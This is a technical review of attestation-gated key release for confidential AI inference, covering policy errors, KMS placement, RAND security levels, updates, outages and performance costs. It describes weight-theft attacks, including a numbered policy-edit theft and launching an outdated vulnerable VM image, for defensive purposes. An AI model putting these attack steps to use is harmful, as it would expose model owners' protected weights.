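| Trustee's documented default | Released | Released | Released | Released |
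| Affirming CPU | Released | Released | Refused | Released |
| Every device present is affirming | Released | Refused | Refused | Released |
| Affirming CPU and exactly eight affirming GPUs | Refused | Refused | Refused | Released |

The policy "every device present is affirming" passes with only an affirming CPU if no GPU appears in the token. It is the easiest policy to get wrong because it seems to cover the GPUs, and it does catch a bad GPU that appears in the token. Limiting the check to GPUs does not help, because the rule then runs over an empty list, and in Rego, as in ordinary logic, a statement about every member of an empty list is true.

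A token can lack GPU claims even if no one has forged evidence. In fitzthum's design, the client in the VM collects evidence from each device it detects. If it detects no confidential GPU, it sends only the CPU's evidence, and no step reports an error. In the discussion of the proposal, another member, sameo, added that a compromised client could also leave devices out. Measuring the client protects against that but not against absent hardware, because even a client that works correctly then has no GPU evidence to send. The hash of the GPU evidence in the CPU's report does not solve this either, because it fixes which evidence the client collected, and an empty collection also has a valid hash.

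If the server really has no GPU, the mistake does little harm, since the weights stay in the VM's protected memory. But if the serving code can use a GPU in normal mode that the client does not report, the weights would cross to it unencrypted, unless the approved image checks the GPU's mode itself and stops.

Counting also doesn't show what happened before the count. fitzthum thought the design was probably sound only if some component checked each device as it joined the VM, because a malicious device might interfere with the client before the client collected any evidence. No such component existed at the time. A third member, zvonkok, replied that GPUs are attached before the VM starts and that a confidential VM gives an unchecked device very little access to memory. That makes the attack harder, but the owner must then rely on the VM's kernel as well as the policy.

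NVIDIA's sample policy in *Configuring attestation* has the empty-list error and a second one. For every result, the policy requires the device type to be "gpu" and then names the claim that holds the measurement result without comparing it with anything. In Rego, this only checks that the claim exists and is not false, although NVIDIA describes it as checking that all the measurements match. The claim's value is a string such as "success", so "comparison-fail", which appears in the same claim in Intel's sample token, would also pass. Unless the verifier stops the process earlier, the sample policy accepts a GPU with the wrong measurements. The policy should compare the claim with "success". It also needs a separate branch for NVSwitches, because it rejects any list that contains one.

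Owners can find errors of this kind by requesting a test key from machines with known faults. NVIDIA's template lists five such tests: an altered VM image, a GPU outside confidential mode, expired verification data, the wrong type of container runtime, and an attempt to run a command inside the container. The system must refuse in all five. The list has no test for a missing GPU, although the template has a field for confirming the number of GPUs. Removing one of the eight GPUs and requesting the key again would be a useful sixth test.

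### Intel's composite policies

Intel's Trust Authority lets one policy test the CPU's and the GPUs' claims together, which Intel calls composite attestation. A single request can cover a TDX confidential VM and up to eight NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs. The policy tests individual claims by name, such as the driver version, rather than ratings, which Trust Authority doesn't provide. The result is either matched or unmatched.

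By default, Trust Authority signs a token even if some policies don't match, and the token lists which policies matched and which did not. Intel's sample token has two policies in each list, and one of the GPU's measurements is wrong. A broker that checked only Intel's signature would accept that token and release the key, so Intel tells the broker's developers to check the lists. The party requesting the token can also set PolicyMustMatch, which makes Trust Authority withhold the token if any requested policy fails.

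The broker should check that the token's list of matched policies includes the identifier of the owner's own policy. Trust Authority also issues tokens for requests that name no policy, and the list of unmatched policies appears only when at least one policy has failed. A broker that checked only for failures would therefore accept a token that no custom policy had tested. The broker can also compare the policy's hash, which is in the token, with the hash of the version the owner approved to detect any change since then.

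If there is no custom policy, Intel's built-in policy applies. For TDX, it confirms that the components producing evidence are genuine and up to date. It does not check whether the machine is trustworthy, and Intel warns users never to rely on it alone.

Intel's composite examples also omit some checks. The example for a server with several GPUs checks the identity and signer of Intel's TDX module and requires debugging to be off. It doesn't check the VM's measurements, so an unapproved image would pass. For the GPUs, it requires NVIDIA's overall result to be true and checks the signatures for every GPU in the token. It doesn't check how many GPUs the token covers, so it would accept a token covering only one passing GPU from a server that should have eight.

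An owner can close both gaps with a few lines of policy, because Intel's version of Rego includes the counting function and the policy can read the VM's measurements. Intel presents its examples as illustrations that may not suit a given use. One of the GPU-only examples would in fact reject a healthy GPU, because it requires the claim that the measurements match to be false.

### The IETF draft for combined results

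A broker that accepts results from both Trustee and Trust Authority needs two sets of rules because their tokens have different layouts. Kostal and colleagues, from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common layout so that an owner can apply the same policy to results from several verifiers. Their proposal is an individual draft rather than an IETF standard. Version 02, published in July 2026, expires on January 20, 2027.

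The draft gives the processor, the VM's start-up and each GPU a separate entry, all using AR4SI's ratings. In Trustee's scheme, an unapproved image lowers the rating of cpu0. Under the draft, it would lower the rating of the VM's entry instead, so the owner could tell a software problem from a hardware problem. Each entry also keeps the device's report separate from the verifier's conclusions.

There is also an overall rating, but its definition is unfinished. According to a note in the text, the current preference is to use the lowest rating among the parts. Until the definition is final, an owner is safer testing every entry.

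The draft's main addition is the claim, described earlier, that all the parts are bound together. Neither Trustee's example policies nor Intel's check for a similar claim. A policy that uses this claim can refuse a VM and a GPU from different machines, even when both have affirming ratings. The owner must either trust the verifier's conclusion about the binding or recheck it using the original evidence, which the token can include.

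The draft's binding claim is optional, so a careful policy must refuse a token that lacks it. The claim's value is text rather than a Boolean, so a rule that only checks that the claim is present would accept "false" and "unknown" as well as "true". The policy also needs to count the GPUs, because the claim could correctly be "true" for a result with no GPU entry. The draft has no claim for how many GPUs there should be.

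Another new claim helps with confidential mode by recording the purpose of the GPU's report. In the sample, the purpose is "CC-Bounce-Buffer", which refers to the staging buffers. GPUs can also produce reports for other purposes, such as managing a data center's equipment. An owner can require the right purpose to prevent anyone from using one of those reports to obtain a key.

The sample token in version 01 shows that an entry can be rated affirming despite security problems. The processor's entry is affirming, but the verifier's claims give the firmware's status as "OutOfDate" and list two Intel security advisories. The entry for the VM's start-up is also affirming, although another claim shows that code-signing enforcement was disabled. The values are invented, and the GPU's model name does not match its measurements, so the sample should not be read as advice on what to accept. But the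 layout permits such combinations, so an owner who needs current firmware should test the firmware's status directly or make sure that the verifier's policy does.

Testing single claims directly is also risky while the draft is changing. Between versions 01 and 02, the prefix "azurevm" was replaced with "tpm" in the names of many start-up claims. Suppose an owner had written the rule `not azurevm_kerneldebug_enabled` to release the key only when kernel debugging is off. In Rego, `not` also succeeds when a claim is missing, so the rule would pass for a token in the new format whether debugging was on or off. If the rule had instead required the claim to equal false, the missing claim would have led to a refusal.

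## Who controls the key and the policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone with permission to edit the release policy can in practice decrypt the model. That person can approve their own machine or remove the attestation requirement, then request the key. The security of the weights therefore depends on a few administrator accounts as much as on the CPU and GPUs.

### Stealing the weights with a policy edit

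Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a model owner who uses Amazon Web Services (AWS) for both the encrypted weights and the KMS. An attacker takes over the owner's administrator account and proceeds as follows.

1. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket.
2. The attacker finds out which key in the KMS protects them.
3. The attacker edits that key's policy to grant themselves permission to decrypt.
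4. The attacker has the KMS unwrap the data key and decrypts the weights on any computer.

This attack doesn't involve a TEE, so the confidential VM can keep running normally and producing valid attestation evidence. The wrapping key stays in the KMS, but the attacker needs only the data key. The attacker still has the weights even if the owner notices and restores the old policy.

The example is hypothetical, but administrator credentials do leak. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* cites dozens of AWS administrator keys that companies and universities accidentally included in public software packages. An attacker could also trick or recruit an administrator, or infect their computer.

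An owner who guards only the release policy is still exposed to a less obvious attack, which changes something the policy relies on. If the attacker adds the hash of their own VM image to the reference values, the unchanged policy will accept that image. The attacker can get the same result by loosening the verifier's attestation policy or by configuring the broker to trust a verifier that the attacker runs.

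NVIDIA assigns the reference values, the verifier's policy, the release policy and the KMS settings to one party, the key-release authority. By default, the authority does not administer the host or the VMs, so a dishonest host administrator cannot edit the policy. But NVIDIA lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator among the threats its design does not cover. The model owner defines the policy, so if the authority is a different company, the owner has to trust it to apply the policy as written.

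Emergency access is easy to overlook. RAND's interviewees described "break glass" arrangements that give certain people, such as operations or legal staff, access to all the relevant encryption keys. These arrangements particularly concerned RAND because they bypass many other defenses and some of the people with this access know little about security.

### Three places for the KMS

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the KMS. The table combines their trade-offs with what follows from them.

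| Location | Whom the owner must trust | What is hard to build | What an attacker gains by taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | The provider and the administrators of the owner's cloud account | Little, since some services already check TEE evidence | Data keys, through a policy edit |
| A machine the owner runs | The owner's own administrators | Secure key storage, a secure connection and a correct check of evidence | Possibly the wrapping keys, and with them every model they protect |
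| A service inside the inference TEE | The chip makers, the authors of the KMS code and whoever approves new versions | Key storage that survives a restart | The key and the decrypted weights |

The cloud provider's own key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, but using it restores much of the trust in the provider that attestation was meant to remove. The provider has physical and network access to the KMS and could bypass its policies. If the same provider also hosts the encrypted weights, it has everything it needs to decrypt them. RAND's stricter guidance calls for keeping encryption keys off devices shared by several organizations, starting at its third security level, which covers criminal groups and insiders. An ordinary shared cloud KMS seems not to meet this requirement.

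In its instructions for AMD confidential VMs on Azure, Microsoft has the owner set the key's release policy and also give the VM's identity permission to release keys from the vault. An attacker who could edit only one of these settings would still fail. The owner gets this protection from administrators only if different people control the two settings.

If the KMS runs on the owner's machine, the provider no longer holds the key, and an attacker can't edit the policy through the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, but that claim is too strong. The owner's KMS has administrators too, and an attacker who steals one of their accounts can do the same damage.

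*C8s* combines a service in the cluster with one that the customer runs. The cluster's service checks the request against the release rules and forwards it, with the evidence, to the customer's service. That service checks the evidence again, encrypts the key for the workload that asked, and can refuse any release. An attacker who edits the cluster's policy gets past only one of the two checks. Customers who can't run such a service can let the cluster release keys directly, but then lose the second check.

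Separate control also helps when two parties have secrets in the same VM. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design for small add-on sets of weights in which the model owner and the client each evaluate the attestation evidence and decide whether to release their own asset. The service also checks each party's role, so a client cannot use its login to gain the owner's control over keys. If both parties relied on one KMS with one administrator, a single stolen account could expose both the weights and the client's data.

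A KMS inside the TEE can generate the key there and never export it, which protects it from both the cloud provider and the owner's administrators. But a confidential VM loses its memory when it shuts down, and some current TEEs have no persistent protected storage. The KMS can run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory, but the keys are lost if it stops. The owner would then need another copy of the weights, which must also be protected. Weights trained outside a TEE have also existed in unencrypted form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies or training inside a TEE from the start.

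Running a KMS in a TEE hides the key from the host, but not from an administrator who can change the KMS's policy with an ordinary command. The system in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts a policy update only if the owner has signed it. The TEE then produces new evidence that reflects the changed policy, so clients can detect the change before they send a request, even if it was signed with a stolen key.

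Google's system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) runs its KMS in a TEE and records both the KMS software and the policies for access to users' data in a public log. A user's device checks that both are in the log before it sends anything. An insider could still write a bad policy but would have to publish it, so the protection depends on someone reading the log. According to the paper, the KMS does not stop attacks that use fake inputs or side channels, such as the length of encrypted data.

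Another approach, described in *EigenAI* (2026), is to split an application's private key among several KMS nodes using a threshold scheme. The paper suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree t − 1 and gives each of n nodes one point on the curve. Any t points determine the polynomial, and therefore the key, but t − 1 points reveal nothing about it. With five nodes and a threshold of three, an attacker who broke into two nodes would learn nothing about the key.

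Each of the five nodes in *EigenAI* sends its share of the key only to a TEE that has proved its state. This protects against policy edits only if the nodes have separate administrators. If one account can change the rules on all five, an attacker who steals its password can still obtain the key.

### The verifier as a second point of control

An attacker who controls the verifier, or has stolen its signing key, can also obtain the data key without changing any policy or reference value. They can sign a token stating that their ordinary server is a confidential VM with eight approved GPUs, and put their own public key in it. The token satisfies the owner's policy, so the broker encrypts the data key to the attacker's public key.

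Azure's key-release feature accepts claims only from Microsoft's attestation service, and each policy names the instance it accepts as its authority, according to Microsoft's *Secure Key Release policy examples for Azure Confidential Computing*. An owner who uses this feature for a model on Azure depends on Microsoft for the host, the key store and the verifier. Moving the key store elsewhere doesn't necessarily end that dependence. The security company Fortanix sells a key manager that can check CPUs through services including Microsoft's, AMD's and Intel's, according to its *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release*. For GPUs, it uses NVIDIA's remote verifier.

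The AMD and Intel services on Fortanix's list mainly supply certificates, which a verifier elsewhere uses to check the evidence. An attacker who broke into a certificate server could withhold certificates or send old ones, but could not create valid new ones without the manufacturer's signing key. Azure's service and NVIDIA's remote verifier check the evidence themselves and return the result, so an attacker who controlled either could approve any machine.

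An owner can avoid relying on someone else's judgment by running a verifier such as Trustee's. The staff who operate the outside service, and the keys with which it signs results, then no longer matter. Several things from the manufacturers remain:

- the Intel or AMD certificates that vouch for the processor's signing key
- the NVIDIA certificates that vouch for each GPU's signing key
- NVIDIA's signed lists of correct driver and firmware measurements
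- the manufacturers' lists of revoked certificates.

The owner can compute the hash of their own VM image but cannot independently determine the correct hash of a GPU's firmware. Evidence from processors also depends partly on trust in the vendor's attestation systems (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

If someone stole a manufacturer's root signing key, they could forge evidence that every verifier would accept, including the owner's. RAND describes a comparable theft in 2011, when attackers broke into the web certificate authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, which exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. The case shows how far the damage from a single compromised authority can spread, but it is weak evidence of how likely such a theft is at a chip maker, because web authorities routinely issue certificates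 to the public.

An owner who runs their own verifier must also implement it correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a KMS incorrectly checks the evidence's signature, an attacker can swap in a malicious image and still pass verification. A small team may be more likely to make that mistake than Intel or Microsoft. An owner worried about both risks can require approval from their own verifier and an outside one, so that a false approval from one wouldn't release the key. Both verifiers would still depend on the same manufacturer certificates, and a failure of either verifier would block every release.

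As a partial check on its own services, Microsoft keeps a public, append-only ledger of who signed which software and when for its attestation service and Managed HSM, one of its key stores. Outsiders can use the ledger to detect secret changes to the record, but a signature in it does not prove that the software is correct or that Microsoft has configured it properly.

Putting the verifier and the key store in one program makes a system simpler but gives an attacker a single target. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, has one service that manages policies, handles attestation and releases secrets, which the paper calls the root of trust for the entire system. Separate services under separate administrators would help only if neither administrator could change both the claims and the rules, and if the broker checked that the attestation result was for its own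 request.

### RAND's requirements for weight keys

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Security level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. Security level 5 (SL5) should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

SL4 calls for confidential computing where it is available, under three conditions. First, the TEE must resist physical attacks. RAND found that GPU confidential computing did not do so in 2024. Second, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and stay there. Third, the TEE may run only audited, signed code that the owner has specified in advance, and this code can output the model's responses but never the weights or the key.

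An external KMS conflicts with the rule about the key because it holds the wrapping key outside the inference TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the inference TEE. Their reading is somewhat more credible because Dan Lahav, one of RAND's authors, was at Pattern Labs, but this also means the two documents are not fully independent. A KMS in its own TEE might satisfy a looser reading, but the data key would still pass from one TEE to the other.

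SL5 protects the weights themselves the way SL4 protects the key. One of the two arrangements RAND allows is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave each month. At that rate, copying out a 1 TB model would take 20 months. RAND expects training and much research to happen on this network.

RAND expects companies to serve models, including on customers' premises, from a new kind of hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that normally stores keys. The new HSM would hold the weights inside a TEE and allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. The hardware would enforce those limits, so approving a different program would not be enough to extract the weights. RAND knew of no such device and concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

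SL5 also forbids any recovery route for keys that protect the weights, so if a key is lost, the data it encrypted is lost too. This prevents break-glass access, but it makes an ordinary mistake much more damaging.

RAND's experts disagreed deeply about both levels. Some thought the measures for the third level would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed overwhelmingly, though, that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, so it does not expect a TEE to protect the weights alone.

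### Approvals, hardware, logs and an offline KMS

The most direct defense against a policy edit is to require approval from more than one person. From Security Level 3 (SL3) up, RAND recommends that at least two people approve each update to sensitive code, with no way to bypass this approval. A release policy should count as sensitive because RAND's definition of sensitive interactions includes those with configuration files that affect security. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours for changes to the code that handles the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

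Calimero Network's *Policy Management* requires two members of the software project's security team to approve every change to the KMS policy that lists the accepted measurements. In the manual procedure, the automated checks run only if someone has attached the right label to the change, so reviewers also need to check for the label.

Such a rule in a code repository doesn't help if an administrator can edit the live policy directly. Microsoft's *Confidential Consortium Framework*, open-source software for building shared services, builds approval into the service itself. Members propose changes and vote on them without having to trust a privileged operator. A KMS built this way could require votes from both the model owner and a hospital whose records it protects. In Trustee, one signature from the owner's private key is enough to change a policy, so an owner who wants two approvals has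 to enforce that by controlling how the key is used.

Requiring several people to approve a change doesn't stop them from colluding, or from approving something they can't judge. A typical change replaces one hash with another, and nobody can tell from the hash whether the new image copies the key. Reviewers need to inspect the source code, build the image themselves and compare its hash with the proposed one. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same image.

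An ordinary HSM uses keys internally, so a KMS administrator can't copy them. This removes a weakness of the owner-run KMS, where someone with full control of the machine might read the wrapping keys from memory. The HSM would not stop the AWS theft, because it would unwrap the data key for any request that the edited policy allowed. But the wrapping key would stay secret, so the owner could still use it to protect new models after shutting the attacker out.

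This advantage disappears if the release policy lets the key itself leave the HSM. Microsoft notes that Azure's key-release feature works only with keys the owner has marked as exportable. The feature therefore stops protecting a key once it sends that key to the VM.

Logs help the owner detect misuse. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* has the broker report each release or refusal with the key ID, request ID and policy version. An unexpected version number is a sign that someone has edited the policy. The owner should also log policy edits, because an alert about an edit may come before the key is released. An administrator who can change the policy may also be able to delete the logs, so for SL4, RAND wants hardware to prevent changes to them, for example by sending them over a one-way link to a separate network.

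A log can't undo a key release. An attacker who has already copied the encrypted weights needs only the data key, which is 32 bytes long for AES-256. After one release, they can decrypt their copy anywhere, and the KMS will record nothing more.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline for particularly risky models and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A KMS that is online for one hour a week is reachable 0.6% of the time. Connecting it by hand also lets someone first compare the policy with the last approved version. If the connection is automatic, an attacker may be able to trigger it with a request.

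An attacker who has already changed the reference values or stolen the encrypted weights can wait for the KMS to reconnect. A service that starts new servers throughout the day would need the KMS online most of the time, which removes most of the benefit of disconnecting it. Disconnecting the KMS also does not protect data keys and weights already in the memory of running VMs.

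## Updates, revocation, outages and running costs

Once the broker has sent the data key to a VM, it cannot take the key back. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A VM that passed attestation on Monday still has readable weights in memory on Friday, even if the owner learned on Wednesday that the VM's image has a serious bug.

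The owner can disable the key in the KMS, but that affects only later requests for it. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the test for a disabled model key passes if decryption fails during boot or start-up. A VM that has already loaded the model does not need to decrypt the files again.

### What the owner can do after release

The release notes for NVIDIA's first full confidential-computing software for the H100 recommend regular attestation. A repeated check can reveal that a GPU has disappeared, or that the VM runs on firmware the owner no longer accepts. It is much less likely to reveal a break-in, because most measurements are taken when software loads. An attacker who exploits a bug in the running inference server changes the contents of memory but not the hash recorded at start-up, so the VM would still pass.

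A failed check also achieves nothing unless it stops the service, but the owner can't switch off a machine that the operator controls. The serving code could instead renew its permission every hour, and erase the weights and stop if the broker refuses. The operator can't remove this rule without changing the image's measurements. However, the code would need a clock that the operator can't slow down, and an attacker who had taken over the VM could disable the rule. NVIDIA's published key-release sequence has no renewal step.

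| Measure | Effect on a running VM | Effect on a copy already taken |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attestation | Detects some changes, but stops nothing by itself | None |
| Short-lived permission to request keys | Prevents requests for further keys after it expires | None |
| Permission that the serving code must renew | Stops the service if the code is intact | None |
| Disabling the key and restarting | Clears the memory and prevents reloading, if the operator cooperates | None |
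| New wrapping key | None | Little, because the data key stays the same |
| New data key and re-encrypted weights | None until a restart | Can make stolen encrypted files useless if the thief never had the old data key |

Nothing in the table helps if the thief has the readable weights, or both the encrypted files and the data key. If the thief has only the encrypted files, the owner can still act. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until they can decrypt them, for example after a later break-in at the KMS.

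Changing the wrapping key is quick because the KMS only has to re-encrypt a 32-byte data key. But that data key still decrypts the old weight files, so a thief who had copied them could break into the KMS a year later, unwrap the key and read the weights. To prevent this, the owner has to encrypt the weights under a new data key and destroy every copy of the old one, including any wrapped copy that the KMS can still open. The stolen files then stay unreadable unless someone breaks the encryption.

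Encrypting model weights under a new key takes much less time than distributing them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports about 13.9 GB/s for AES-256-GCM on one processor core, so encrypting 1 TB takes about 72 seconds. Sending the same 1 TB to a customer over a 10-gigabit link takes at least 13 minutes. Every site needs the new files before the owner retires the old key, or a VM that restarts at a site without them will fail.

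Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model, because theft of that key could expose them all. A separate key for each customer would also let the model's owner cut off one customer without interrupting the others.

### A routine update

Almost any software update changes a measurement. NVIDIA's list includes the bootloader, kernel, drivers, inference server and any configuration that affects the policy. A VM image update could go as follows.

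1. The owner builds the new image and records its measurements.
2. The owner starts it on a test server and confirms that it can obtain a worthless test key.
3. The owner adds the new reference values beside the old ones.
4. The operator replaces the running VMs a few at a time. Both versions can obtain the real key, so an old VM that crashes can still restart.
5. After the last old VM has gone, the owner removes the old values and confirms that the broker refuses the old image.

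NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new measurements, approval of the policy change and preserved "rollback values", which let the owner return to the old version if the new one fails. It does not specify whether the old values should stay active. An owner is safer keeping them in a separate record and adding them back to the policy only when necessary, with the same approvals as any other policy change.

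An update to the GPU driver changes both the image's hash and the driver version in the GPU's report. The owner has to approve both changes, or the new VM will fail one of the checks.

Firmware updates need coordination because the operator installs the firmware and the owner controls the reference values. If the operator installs an update before the owner changes those values, the servers reboot and cannot get the key. The operator may not be able to undo the update either. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, users of its confidential modes have no supported way to downgrade HGX Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. It is therefore sensible to update one server and check that it receives the key before updating the rest.

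While old and new versions are both valid, the policy may accept combinations that nobody has tested. If it has separate lists for VM images, processor firmware and GPU firmware, each with an old and a new entry, it accepts eight combinations. The owner may have tested only the all-old and all-new ones.

### Starting an old image to get the key

Owners can easily forget to remove old reference values because the service works even if they remain. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the resulting attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". It can happen, for example, when the owner has moved to version 2 of an image but left version 1's hash among the reference values, and version 1 has a bug that lets a specially written request run any program inside the VM.

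1. The attacker, who controls the host, keeps a copy of version 1.
2. The attacker starts it as a real confidential VM with an approved GPU in confidential mode.
3. The VM produces accurate, up-to-date evidence, and the broker sends it the data key.
4. The attacker sends the malicious request, and their program runs inside the VM.
5. The program copies out the key or the weights.

The nonce and signature checks don't help, because the evidence is new and nobody has forged it. Encrypting the reply to the VM's public key doesn't help either, because the attacker gets in after the VM has decrypted the reply.

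The owner has to remove the hash of every flawed image from the policy. Hashes have no order, so the policy cannot use them to require "version 2 or later" the way it can require a minimum driver version. Giving version 2 a new data key would not prevent the attack if version 1 could still get the old key, because the attacker would load the old encrypted files, which may contain exactly the same weights.

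The choice is harder if the owner discovers the bug while every server still runs version 1. If the owner removes its hash immediately, no more keys are released to version 1, but any VM that crashes stays down until version 2 is ready. If the owner waits for the operator to replace every VM, and that takes three days, an attacker has three days to start a VM of their own. NVIDIA's change-control list includes an emergency stop for key release, which must have a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. For very valuable weights, using the emergency stop seems better, because the owner can recover from an outage but not from a theft. It does not protect VMs that are already running, which the attacker can reach through the same bug.

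### When part of the service is down

NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the system to "fail closed", meaning that it refuses to release the key, when evidence, reference values, policy or collateral do not match. Collateral is the supporting data a verifier needs from manufacturers, such as certificates and revocation lists. NVIDIA's acceptance tests apply the same rule to expired collateral and a KMS outage.

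If the verifier, broker or KMS goes down, VMs that have already loaded the weights keep answering requests, but new ones cannot start serving. For example, if 40 servers are at full load and the operator starts 20 more during a broker outage, the new servers boot but cannot get the key, so they add no capacity. A power cut during the outage would be worse, because the original 40 servers would lose the weights from memory and need the key again.

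Some restarts are unavoidable. According to the H100 release notes, a VM must restart once it reaches the limits of the AES-GCM standard for encrypting data between processor and GPU. Kubernetes also restarts programs and moves them between machines automatically, and NVIDIA covers both events in its runbook for Kubernetes deployments. Each new confidential VM needs the key again.

Relying on several services also makes failure more likely. If key release needs the verifier, collateral service, broker and KMS, and each is independently available 99.9% of the time, then key release works 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time. No new VM can start for the remaining 35 or so hours a year, compared with about 9 hours for a single service.

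In the GPU check that *EnclaveX* describes, the verifier checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any certificate has been revoked. Accepting the GPU when that service can't be reached would keep the fleet running during an outage. But if the verifier's traffic crosses the operator's network, an operator with a revoked GPU could block the service and receive the key.

A cache is a reasonable compromise, and NVIDIA's configuration template allows a local one in place of its online collateral service. If the verifier accepts cached answers for 24 hours, new VMs can start during most outages shorter than a day. But if NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate just after a refresh, that GPU can still obtain keys for up to 24 hours.

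Expired reference data can block key release even when every server is working. Running VMs don't use this data, so nobody may notice the problem for weeks, until the next restart fails. An owner could find it earlier by having a small VM request a test key every hour.

NVIDIA's tests require a usable error message and a record of the error type, so staff can tell a KMS outage from a policy refusal. In either case, NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows the operator to use emergency access to restart or replace a VM, but not to obtain keys. If the operator changes a measured component while doing so, key release stops until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

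The operator can reduce the damage from an outage by keeping spare servers running with the model already loaded, but this leaves expensive GPUs idle and puts readable weights on more machines. A second broker and KMS at another site would avoid the idle GPUs but give attackers another place to look for the keys. NVIDIA's pages describe what should happen in each failure but give no failure rates or recovery times.

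### The cost of starting a VM

Starting a VM involves attestation, key release, decryption and loading. *EnclaveX* measured attestation on an Intel TDX VM with one H200 GPU, using Trustee as the verifier. Attestation averaged 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 seconds. *EnclaveX* checks the application separately, which added about 0.015 seconds.

Production systems could well be slower. The verifier ran on the same host as the VM, and Intel's certificates were already cached locally. Because the processor was a pre-production model, the researchers had to skip the function that verifies Intel's signed report. They also skipped GPU measurements that Trustee did not recognize. A server with eight GPUs would need eight GPU reports, which *EnclaveX* did not test.

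Even a much slower check would add little overhead. A 1.16-second check repeated every hour would take up 0.03% of the time, and the service could keep answering requests while it ran.

Loading the weights probably takes longer than attestation. The Blackwell benchmark paper measures the encrypted link from processor to GPU at about 10 GB/s per GPU, but does not measure attestation or VM start-up. Only about one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU, and adding threads does not make it faster. The paper also gives 3.5 GB/s with confidential mode, against 51.6 GB/s without it, and does not explain why the two confidential figures differ.

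Splitting 1 TB of weights across eight GPUs gives 125 GB each. Sending each GPU its share would take 12.5 seconds at 10 GB/s or 36 seconds at 3.5 GB/s, compared with 2.4 seconds at the unencrypted speed. Decrypting the files beforehand would take 72 seconds on one core, or 9 seconds if eight cores worked on different chunks. These estimates assume that storage can supply the data fast enough and that all eight links run at full speed together.

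None of the three performance studies measured a complete start, from boot to first answer. NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* tells customers to measure attestation, key release, decryption and loading, and restarts on each system, but gives no figures.

### The cost of each request

According to NVIDIA, attestation adds no overhead to individual requests after start-up. The continuing overhead comes from confidential mode itself, and the table shows how much this mode reduced throughput in each study. Lengths are in text tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), not attestation tokens.

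| Study | GPUs | Model | Input / output tokens | Requests at once | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,024 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 8,192 / 1,024 | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 3.6% |
| Blackwell benchmark | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Blackwell benchmark | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 / 2,048 | 32 | 1.5% |
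| Blackwell benchmark | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 1,024 / 256 | 32 | 14.4% |
| Blackwell benchmark | 1 B200, unmodified software | Qwen3-8B | Not given | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% |
| *EnclaveX* | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 128 / 128 | Batches of 1 to 64 | 35% to 63% as reported |

In NVIDIA's tests, confidential mode reduced performance by an average of 3.9%. NVIDIA's headline figure is "up to 98%" of normal performance, which only two of the 14 settings reached. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token, the delay before an answer begins, but its table does not include the results.

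The figures from *EnclaveX* look worse partly because of how it calculates them. It reports that the time between tokens rose by 35.2% to 73.9%. This is consistent with its throughput figures only if they express the loss as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the loss would then be about 26% to 39%, close to the Blackwell result for a small model with unmodified software.

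Small models suffer more because much of the cost is fixed. In the Blackwell tests, each instruction to start a piece of work on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. With Qwen3.5-9B and eight requests at once, the software sent about 185 such instructions for each step of generation:

185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

A step normally took 4.51 milliseconds, so the added delay cut throughput by a third. Larger models and batches take longer per step, so the same delay reduces their throughput by a smaller proportion. Software can also record a whole step and submit it as one instruction, which reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

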